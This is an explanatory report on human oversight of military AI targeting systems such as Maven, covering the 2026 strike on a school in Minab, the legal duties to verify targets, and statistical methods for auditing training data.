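# Human oversight of military AI when the data may be wrong or tampered with

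## Where data enters military AI and what human oversight is for

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, plan strikes and, in some weapons, select and attack targets. Human oversight means that people check what these systems produce, approve or stop the action that follows, and answer for it afterwards. Both the systems and the people overseeing them work from data such as drone video, radar tracks, intercepted messages and lists of known sites. When that data is wrong, software that runs as designed can still recommend an attack on the wrong building.

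Targeting mistakes predate the current wave of AI. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, both of which happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. With AI, far more data goes into each decision, and the person deciding has seen a much smaller share of it.

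### Decision support systems and autonomous weapon systems

A decision support system is software that gathers and analyses data and gives recommendations to people, who decide. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Patriot and Aegis, air defence systems that the US military deployed in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators switch that mode on. Software that ranks targets for an artillery headquarters counts as decision support if a person approves the firing order, even if the software then transmits it.

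*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support to the 1970s, when the software relied on intricate decision trees that its developers built by hand. Such a system always gives the same output for the same input. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems instead find patterns in large sets of examples. An engineer can find a mistake in a range formula by reading it, but cannot find a learned model's errors that way, and those errors may come from examples that nobody in the headquarters has ever looked at.

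International debate, including the talks at the United Nations, has concentrated on autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that decision support may be the more influential use of AI. They are wary of the word "support" because these systems can reduce a person's role in a decision as well as assist with it. Most of the AI targeting systems best known from recent wars are decision-support systems, including Israel's Gospel and Lavender, Ukraine's Delta and the American Maven Smart System.

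### The Maven Smart System

Maven grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over and has been the main contractor since. By March 2026, every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in each region of the world) was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* puts the total for the 38-day air campaign at 13,000 strikes.

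Maven's main function is to combine data from many sources on one map. At Central Command, which covers the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The feeds include drone video, satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals, documents, and the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. Analysts used to collect such material from disconnected systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different locations. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of those systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

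Two kinds of AI analyze this material. Computer-vision models search images and video for objects such as vehicles, and draw a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let an analyst ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections over time, and draft possible courses of action. Developers often train or adapt a vision model on images chosen for the task, whereas a language model learns from web text, books, code and other general material assembled by a commercial company. The language model used during the Iran war was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute over contract terms.

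The user confirms or rejects the vision models' labels and selects a target. An algorithm suggests and ranks the available aircraft or other weapons, which the user compares by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches its effects through the same interface. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that the Army's version of Maven passes target details and firing orders to artillery units once a human has approved them.

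CSIS says military AI speeds up targeting without loss of analytical rigour, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that people under time pressure find its recommendations difficult to verify independently. The public figures can't settle this disagreement because they cover targets, users and staff (a cell of about 20 people now does work that took some 2,000 in 2003) but not how often the targets were wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. But the number of US strikes its algorithms aided remains classified, which limits what outsiders can conclude.

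### One recommendation from sensor to decision

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined targeting case that shows where each kind of data enters. The first is training data, the labeled examples from which an AI model learns long before the operation. Maven's first models in Somalia learned from thousands of hours of drone footage shot over that country. A model carries whatever it learns from this data, including mistakes, into every later use, while the footage stays with the developers.

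In the imagined case, analysts ask the system to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles at one site, and social media posts in which residents mention unusual military movement. These are live data, meaning sensor feeds, positions and reports that arrive during an operation. To turn them into a target, the system also needs stored intelligence, meaning records kept in databases for use during operations, such as target lists and site descriptions. A camera can show a walled compound with trucks in the yard, but it usually takes a record to establish what the compound is for and whether the building next door is a clinic. Live data and stored intelligence together make up the operational data.

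The analysts receive a ranked list in which each entry gives a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the civilian harm a strike would cause. Each entry combines all the kinds of data. The confidence level depends on what the model learned in training, the location on a live feed, and the harm estimate largely on stored descriptions of the surrounding buildings. An error in any of these data reaches the analyst as a number that looks precise.

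An analyst then chooses a target and asks the system for ways to strike it. New intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks again, but only for aircraft already in the area. Those aircraft carry a weapon with a larger blast radius, so the system raises its estimate of civilian harm. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer have to weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to people nearby.

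How much time people have to check the data depends on the kind of target. Planners prepare deliberate targets in advance from a list. The standard US cycle for planning air strikes takes 72 hours, about 24 of them for developing and nominating targets. Dynamic targets appear during operations, and the force handles them at once. Deliberate targeting leaves time to check a stored record, but the record may also go out of date in that time. Dynamic targeting depends much more on what the sensors show at that moment.

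Shabibi recounts a real case of the fast kind. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A third, who lost an arm, said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his account, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but that detection could not establish whether the men inside were fighters.

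### How data goes wrong

Faults differ in where they enter and in whether anyone intended them. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Fault | Where it enters | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Training data | The people labelling images mark buses as troop carriers, and the model learns to do the same. |
| Missing cases | Training data | All the footage shows desert, and the model has to find vehicles in snow. |
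| Outdated record | Stored intelligence | A target list still shows a barracks where there is now a school. |
| Record not passed on | Stored intelligence | One headquarters learns that a warehouse has become a clinic, while the one planning the strike keeps its old copy. |
| Sensor error | Live data | A drone misreports its own position, so everything it films appears in the wrong place on the map. |
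| Deliberate tampering | Any of the three | An intruder changes a site's coordinates in a database. |
| Enemy deception | Mostly live data | Inflatable tanks stand in a field to draw fire away from real ones. |

Missing cases lead to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which people use it. An outdated record was behind the strike on a school in Minab during the Iran war. Planners also routinely face records that don't reach everyone who needs them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe target lists in spreadsheets and slides that different commands struggle to keep consistent, with version errors that could harm civilians or friendly troops. They see a shared system such as Maven as the solution. It would remove the conflicting copies, but a mistake in the one remaining copy would reach everyone.

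Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. It can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular signal. Spoofing is a form of deception that feeds a sensor or receiver false signals, which it processes as real, and it requires no access to the defender's computers. Commanders have to expect deception routinely because the laws of war permit it. According to the list of customary rules in Henckaerts (2005), *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, ruses are lawful as long as they break no other rule.

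When designing checks, it matters whether errors are accidental or deliberate. A random sample of records will give a fair idea of how common accidental errors are. But an enemy chooses which record to alter or which scene to stage, and tries to make it look right. A database could score very well on a sampling test and still contain the one false entry an enemy planted.

### What oversight is supposed to secure

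Human oversight takes two basic forms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as with Maven's firing orders to artillery. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, as when an operator watches an air defence system in automatic mode. If the person does nothing, through doubt or lack of time, the attack goes ahead only when the human is on the loop.

The law makes people responsible for checking targets. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to ..." that the target is a military objective, and that it is neither civilian nor under special protection. If it becomes apparent that they were mistaken, they must cancel or suspend the attack. By June 2025 the treaty had 175 parties, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol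 I to the Geneva Conventions*, but the United States and Iran had signed without ratifying and Israel had not signed. The study by Henckaerts, which the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned, found that both duties are also part of customary law, which binds all states whatever treaties they have ratified. Both duties also apply in civil wars.

"Feasible" means that the law requires what circumstances allow, not certainty. The duty still concerns facts, which come from intelligence. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) identifies three decisions under international humanitarian law (IHL) that depend on intelligence: whether the target is military, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and what precautions to take. A commander can reason through all three in good faith and still attack a school if the record is false. Whether confirming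 a machine's label amounts to doing everything feasible seems to depend on what else the reviewer could have consulted in the time available.

US policy uses a looser phrase. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording sets no particular level and does not mention approval of each attack. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that that year's revision left the wording unchanged and that it was central to the American position at the United Nations. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover decision support at all.

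### When the reviewer sees only what the machine saw

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. That promise leaves largely open what those people know when they decide. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that oversight breaks down when people stay in the process but cannot properly scrutinise anything because they have to move too fast, lack access to the underlying data, or work in an institution that rewards speed. It cites reports of officers who took as little as twenty seconds to approve a system's outputs and used that time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic.

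Extra time would help only up to a point. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional case that uses real technology, an analyst has three minutes to review a man whom software has scored seven out of ten as a likely enemy fighter. The system has translated his intercepted message as "launching soon". The analyst can see the original but does not know the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. With three hours, the analyst could read every item behind the score carefully, but would still have only the items the software used, in the software's own translation. The analyst would also need independent evidence, which comes from a different source than the AI's recommendation, such as a report from somebody who has been to the place.

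Fusion makes this harder to notice, since material from one source can appear on screen in several forms. There may also be no human author to question. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that the head of the US geospatial intelligence agency said Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026.

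In the outdated barracks example, the satellite image shows a large building inside a wall, as a barracks might be. The map label reads "barracks" because it comes from the old record, and the estimate of civilian harm is low because that record mentions no civilians. A conscientious reviewer finds that the image, the label and the estimate agree, and approves the strike. The screen could have looked the same if the building had still been a barracks.

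## The strike on a school in Minab and the outdated record behind it

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The building had once been part of the neighboring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had been a school for about ten years, but the American target record still listed it as military.

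The missiles struck between about 10:00 and 10:45, during morning lessons. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved the children into a prayer room and phoned parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room, and a third probably landed nearby. A later Bloomberg investigation, summarised in Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026), counted two missiles rather than three.

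Estimates of the number killed run from 108 to 175. The low figure comes from doctors at the local hospital, who estimated on the first evening that they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably an undercount. A resident of Minab passed their estimate to the Associated Press, whose story Airwars carries. Iranian authorities gave the high figure to the New York Times, according to Human Rights Watch. Iranian state media first reported about 150 dead and later 168. The two most detailed counts nearly agree. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the city prosecutor's count of 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and independent investigators' count of 157 dead, including 123 children. Foreign reporters could not easily check these figures, and AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) says the agency could not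 get to the site.

### How the school stayed on the target list

Some time between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Somebody painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. According to Bloomberg's analysis of commercial satellite images, the new walls and entrances were finished by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Either of two US agencies could have found the change by comparing a new image with an old one, or by searching for the site online. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had labelled the building a military target, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency examines satellite images for the military.

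How obvious the change was depends on what an analyst looked at. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, calls the differences in the imagery subtle and argues that reviewers who did not compare current photos with older ones had little reason to doubt the label. CNN's sources, cited by Babel, said the school stood only about 60 metres from the base. But Gizmodo quotes a Washington Post reporter who found that the school's murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years. Playground markings would also be unusual on a naval base, so the differences seem more noticeable than Albergotti suggests.

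Bloomberg reported that in 2019 at least one analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main intelligence database for targeting. The remarks never reached the people who prepared the strike. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures that investigators found. According to its headline, the note identified a school, while Torpey mentions only changes at the site. Even a remark about new walls should have been enough for someone to look again. The analyst had already done the hard part, and in the almost seven years before the strike, someone only needed to copy the remark into the official entry or search both systems.

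So the DIA's entry stayed unchanged, and the agency passed it to Central Command, which ran the American side of the campaign. Officers there reportedly derived the target coordinates from that entry without checking it against current images or other intelligence. US doctrine required such checks. Just Security cites the joint targeting manual, under which officers must use current data and are expected to review every kind of intelligence rather than accept a label inherited from a database. Independent evidence from people on the ground would have helped, but the US had few human sources in southern Iran.

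Military lawyers review targets at each level of this process to confirm that they are lawful. In Just Security's view, this review would not have exposed the error because it started from the same DIA label. A lawyer could still have asked when someone had last confirmed the label and on what evidence.

Planners entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours now took minutes. Commanders may also have had an explicit warning. CNN reported in July, citing three unnamed sources, that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them. The New Arab's summary of that report, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), gives the reason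 as "expediency". Harici's summary adds that the intelligence on certain targets was years out of date and that commanders wanted to "speed things up". The sources said that ignoring the alerts contributed directly to the strike on the school.

Commanders could have held back every target with such a warning until someone had checked a recent image. That would have taken time and probably shortened the target list for the first day, when the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault. As the sources describe them, the warnings concerned the age of the intelligence and did not identify one of the buildings as a school. CNN's sources gave no public figure for how many other targets carried the same alert.

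Former military officials told Albergotti that human reviewers would normally check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike to confirm that they were still legitimate. If the reviewers saw an anomaly, they would ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The order of these steps is a weakness, because the tool best able to find a change is used only after a person has noticed something odd. Running the comparison on every fixed target with an old record would have avoided this weakness.

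Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and such teams across the department had lost roughly 90 per cent of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. A specialist with a list of nearby schools and clinics, or just an internet connection, would have had a good chance of finding the problem.

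Just Security suggests there may have been one last chance to check the target, after the first missile landed. If the crews had programmed all the missiles in advance, there was probably no chance to reconsider. If someone released the later missiles separately, looking at the damage from the first might have shown that children were inside. The Pentagon has not said which happened.

### What officials have confirmed

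Very little of this account comes from anyone speaking on the record. President Trump blamed Iran in March, although Iran has no Tomahawks, the type of missile that hit the school. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told the Washington Post much the same, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) ran. Admiral Cooper of Central Command came closest to a public admission on 19 May, when he said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, as Shalev recounts. In June Trump said that "nobody" had attacked a girls' school intentionally.

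The table sets out what each main point rests on.

| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Cooper's statement in May; experts' identification of Tomahawk parts in photographs |
| The building had become a school years earlier | Satellite images and the school's website, which anyone could check |
| The DIA record still listed it as military | Unnamed sources of the New York Times and CNN |
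| An analyst recorded changes in 2019 | Bloomberg and Los Angeles Times reporting on the unpublished inquiry |
| Commanders ignored warnings about old intelligence | Three unnamed sources of CNN |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the unpublished inquiry |

Several news organisations got the same account of the DIA record from their own sources, so it is fairly reliable. The claims about ignored warnings and reliance on Maven each come from a single organisation's reporting. Most of the blame depends on those two claims, and people inside an investigation can have reasons to direct it towards commanders or a contractor.

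The Pentagon's report could settle much of this. Its investigators opened a further inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A month after the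 elections, the Pentagon does not appear to have released it.

### The dispute over AI's part

Early reports blamed Claude, Maven's language model, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. In March, Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos to build target lists ahead of a war. They said the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound would have come from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school.

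That may well be true of an AI system that had been told to look, but it reveals little about Maven as Central Command was using it. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some personnel relied too heavily on the software, and that some users expected it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence. It is not clear why. Their behaviour resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. They seem to have assumed that the record was sound because the software gave no warning. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, had told Albergotti in March that there would be a risk of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs".

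Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven. After the strike, though, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. If so, such a check was technically possible. Before the strike, some staff were relying on Maven to make one, but it had no such function. Nobody has published how many bad records the new functions miss, which matters because users now have a better reason to rely on them.

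The March and September accounts are compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and trust in Maven helps explain why nobody caught it at the final stage. This kind of error can happen without AI, as an outdated map reportedly contributed to the Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999. The concern raised in Just Security is that software may have made an old record look like the result of careful analysis by the time it reached the strike plan. A planner who opens an old file can see its age, but the same entry looks like a current finding when it appears near the top of a new list.

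Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. Bloomberg's sources say users wrongly expected Maven to flag stale records, while CNN's say software did flag them and commanders ignored the flags. The alerts may have been in a program other than Maven, or may have reached senior officers but not the people who worked on the list. If Maven had no alerts, Palantir's new functions address the problem directly. If commanders saw alerts and overrode them to save time, adding more would do little unless somebody also had the authority to hold back a flagged target.

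### Legal assessments of the failure to verify

Most legal criticism of the strike concerns the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, which binds the United States as customary law. Amnesty International (2026) saw signs of a failure to take feasible precautions, which it called a serious breach of international humanitarian law. Just Security finds reliance on years-old data hard to reconcile with the duty to verify, because the target was a fixed building and unclassified satellite images showed its new use. Whether an object is military also depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time", so a label that was correct in 2012 does not make a strike in 2026 lawful. When in doubt, an attacker must presume that a school is civilian.

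The United States applies a more lenient test, which requires only a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful. The question remains whether it was reasonable to rely on a label that nobody had checked for years. Just Security concludes that a sincere but negligent belief may reduce a person's guilt but does not make the strike lawful. It treats the failure to verify as a separate violation from hitting a civilian building.

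Whether the strike was also a war crime depends largely on what the people responsible knew. Just Security doubts that it was one under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined. The statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. A commander can also be liable for consciously disregarding clear information about a violation, but Just Security found no evidence that anyone had specifically warned commanders about the mislabelled building. Its analysis is based on the preliminary inquiry and does not consider CNN's later report of warnings.

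A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Human Rights Watch (2026) explains that this category includes attacks not directed at a specific military objective. The mission found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, notes that the mission also rejected the explanation that the missiles were meant for the base and hit the school by accident. In the mission's view, the failure to verify "went beyond mere negligence" because US forces aimed at the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

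CNN's account, if accurate, would lend some support to that finding. A commander who approves a target after reading that the intelligence is years old has accepted some risk of being wrong. But old records can be wrong in many ways, and a commander can know that a record is old without knowing that the target may be a school. A lawyer defending the commander would argue this, though it is hard to say how strong the argument would be without the text of the warnings.

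According to *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story published by Ynet, the mission also found that US forces had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not sufficiently verified it. This does not fit easily with the main press accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry, which do not mention a commander. If the claim is right, planners had a second piece of information to check, and the old label would have made the intelligence about the commander easier to believe.

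"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission worked without American cooperation and, according to Shalev, wrote to Washington three times without receiving a reply. The Defense Department declined to comment on the mission's report, and a senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians.

Just Security considers a court-martial for dereliction of duty more realistic than a war crimes trial. US military law makes it an offence for service members to neglect a duty they knew about or should have known about, and a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. The offence covers only people in uniform, not civilian analysts or contractors' employees. The prosecutor would also have to tie the failure to a particular person, which could be difficult because the DIA kept the label,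 Central Command's officers used it and the lawyers relied on it when they reviewed the target.

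## Checking training data for errors and gaps

Correcting one database entry would have removed the false record at Minab, which concerned a single building. Removing an error from training data takes more work, because developers usually have to fix the examples and train the model again. To find such errors, developers can first define the labels, then document the dataset, measure how often labellers agree, re-label a sample, compare the data with the places and conditions of use, and finally test the trained model on data it has not seen. The order matters because people who re-label a sample under a loose definition will repeat the original mistakes. These checks are suited to honest errors, and finding deliberate poisoning requires other methods.

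### What the labels mean

Labels for vehicles are fairly easy to define. The instructions can specify whether a pickup truck with a mounted gun counts as military, and the picture usually shows whether there is a gun. "Combatant" is much harder, because it is a legal status that depends on what people do and which organisation they belong to, and photographs and phone records rarely establish either. If the definition is too broad, the dataset will contain civilians marked as combatants even when labellers apply it perfectly.

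Something like this reportedly happened with Lavender, the Israeli system for identifying suspected militants. Fortune (2024), summarising an investigation based on Israeli intelligence sources, reports that Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives from photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections. The training data also included some civil defence workers. Lavender then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of those characteristics they matched. Rescue workers may well phone local officials and drive to bombed buildings, so including some of them in the training data could raise the scores of others.

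The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* reports that, according to insiders, the military lowered the "bar of what a Hamas operative is", after which police and civil defence workers were flagged as Hamas members. The Israeli military told reporters in April 2024 that it does not use AI to designate people as targets, according to The Washington Times (2024).

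Lavender reportedly produced at least 37,000 recommendations in six weeks with an error rate of 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly identified. But that rate depends on how the people who measured it defined an operative. If they used a loose definition that included civil defence workers, they would have counted those workers as correct identifications, and the true number of civilians on the list could be well above 3,700.

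Even a careful written definition can leave open the hardest question, which is who counts as a combatant. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reproduces an entry from a codebook (the written instructions that labellers follow) for news reports of violence in Pakistan. The entry covers state violence against "combatant non-state, sub-national groups, or clandestine agents". It puts drone attacks in a separate category, and its example of a correct match is a report that the army had killed four more militants. But the entry uses the word "combatant" to define combatants, and it gives no instruction for cases where the army is the only source for the claim that the dead were militants. A model trained on such labels would learn to apply these terms as the army does.

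In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) present a way to find weak category definitions before anyone relies on them. They had a language model label reports of political violence in Pakistan using a codebook with twelve categories, then compared its labels with the original human ones. "Government attack on civilians" was one of the worst categories. Human coders had also given that label to 85% of the reports the model put in the category, but the model found only 46% of the reports the coders had put in it. A single accuracy score for all twelve categories would not have shown how many of these reports the model missed.

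Tai and Li then read five to ten documents for each frequent mix-up to find the cause. In some cases the model's label or the human's label broke a clear rule. In others the rule was unclear, or the case could not be settled without a new decision about the concept. They rewrote only the unclear rules and tested the new wording on reports they had set aside, where it reduced the errors. The same procedure would work for images. It would also show where rewording is not enough. If labellers disagree about off-duty police officers, for example, a lawyer has to decide who counts as a combatant before labelling starts.

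### Documenting the data and measuring agreement

Good documentation covers the sensor, place, date, season and viewing angle of each image, the number of different vehicles or sites in the set, and which version of the label definitions each labeller used. It also covers the data's provenance, meaning where it came from, who changed it and when. Without these details, an auditor cannot tell whether the data suits a new operation or trace a strange result to its cause.

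The size of a dataset is a poor guide to its variety. Wood and colleagues discuss a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose targeting algorithm was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 frames. That is a little over nine hours of footage at 24 frames per second, or less than four hours at 60. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a few hours of video may show only a few dozen vehicles. The frames would be more varied if they came from many separate recordings, but we can't tell from the total whether they did.

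A dataset's reported size can also be inflated by accident. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) uses ATRNet-STAR, a large public set of radar images of vehicles. The dataset's creators reported 194,324 images, but this figure counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

Secrecy makes documentation harder for armed forces than for companies. Pierson (2026), a former head of analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), writes in *Sensing the Threat* that classification rules routinely keep developers from seeing the imagery they need to retrain a model. Pierson also stresses negative examples, meaning images that contain no target or only something that resembles one, which often matter as much as positive ones. For example, a model trained on images of a thousand missile launchers and no fuel tankers has had little chance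 to learn to tell them apart.

Once the definition and the records are in order, two or more people label the same items separately and compare results. The plain percentage of matches can be misleading when most images are empty. Suppose two labellers each mark 5% of images as military, entirely at random. They will both say "military" for 0.25% of the images and both say "not military" for 90.25%, so they agree 90.5% of the time without looking at anything. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, corrects for this:

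alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two labellers disagree on 5% of images when chance alone would produce 9.5% disagreement, alpha is only about 0.47, even though they agree on 95%.

High agreement among coders may come from habits that nobody wrote down. Tai and Li cite a codebook for political statements whose original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The first team had presumably settled many difficult cases in conversation. A military team could test for this by giving its written instructions to analysts from another unit and checking whether their labels match. Matching labels can still be wrong, since a whole team can learn the same overbroad idea of a combatant.

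### Re-labelling a sample

To estimate how many labels are wrong, experienced analysts relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. Suppose they check 300 items and find no errors. If 1% or more of all labels were wrong, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The analysts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample has no errors, dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same limit, so lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 items with no errors.

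An error rate just under 1% still leaves almost 10,000 wrong labels in a dataset of a million images. The calculation also assumes that the second set of labels is right. For hard cases, the auditors need better evidence than another look at the same picture, such as a report from someone who visited the site.

The bigger weakness of a random sample is that it can miss errors in rare cases. Suppose ambulances make up 0.4% of the images. A random sample of 300 will contain about one of them (300 × 0.004 = 1.2), and there is a 30% chance that it will contain none. Even if every ambulance in the dataset were labeled "military truck", the audit might well find no error. The auditors would need about 75,000 random items to collect 300 ambulances, so drawing a separate sample of ambulances takes far less work. A dataset of 100,000 images would contain only about 400 ambulances, so the team could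 check them all.

A search for the label "ambulance" finds only the correctly labelled images among those 400 and misses the ones labelled as trucks or vans. The auditors should therefore also sample the categories that look most similar, and use other information where they have it, for instance by pulling every vehicle image taken near a hospital.

### Comparing coverage with the conditions of use

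Correctly labelled data can still leave out conditions that the model will face. A coverage check starts with a list of the conditions in which the force will use the model: the terrain, season, light, sensor, viewing angle and types of object, including civilian objects likely to be nearby. The auditors then count the images for each combination. If all the footage came from a hot, dry country, for example, many of the combinations expected in a winter mountain campaign would have no images. Developers can collect the missing images, or commanders can forbid use of the model in those conditions.

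Shaya measured how much one kind of gap in training data degrades performance. The experiment used radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken at depression angles (how steeply the radar points down) of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on some angles and tested them on others, always with the same amount of training data.

| Gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
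|---|---|
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83% and 89% when tested at that same angle. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because it left fewer images at the angle closest to the test angle. The result might differ with much more data. Telling 40 similar vehicles apart is harder than telling a tank from a car, so the size of the drop matters more here than the absolute scores.

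Filling only part of a gap in the training data made the network less accurate on the part left unfilled. Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but included the other 10 types only from 45 degrees away. Accuracy on those 10 types was 9%, compared with 22% when no type had any images at the test angle. The network labeled almost 90% of their images as one of the other 30 types. It seems to have learned to label any vehicle at the test angle as one of the 30 types it was trained on at that angle.

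A military dataset might hold overhead images of every enemy missile launcher but only roadside photographs of fuel lorries. If the same effect occurred, the model would often label a lorry seen from above as a launcher. Users would have little reason to suspect a problem, because the model would do well on real launchers. Shaya suggests a safeguard that doesn't require a better network. The force always knows the angle of its own images, so software can compare that angle with the angle of the nearest training example of each candidate vehicle, and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

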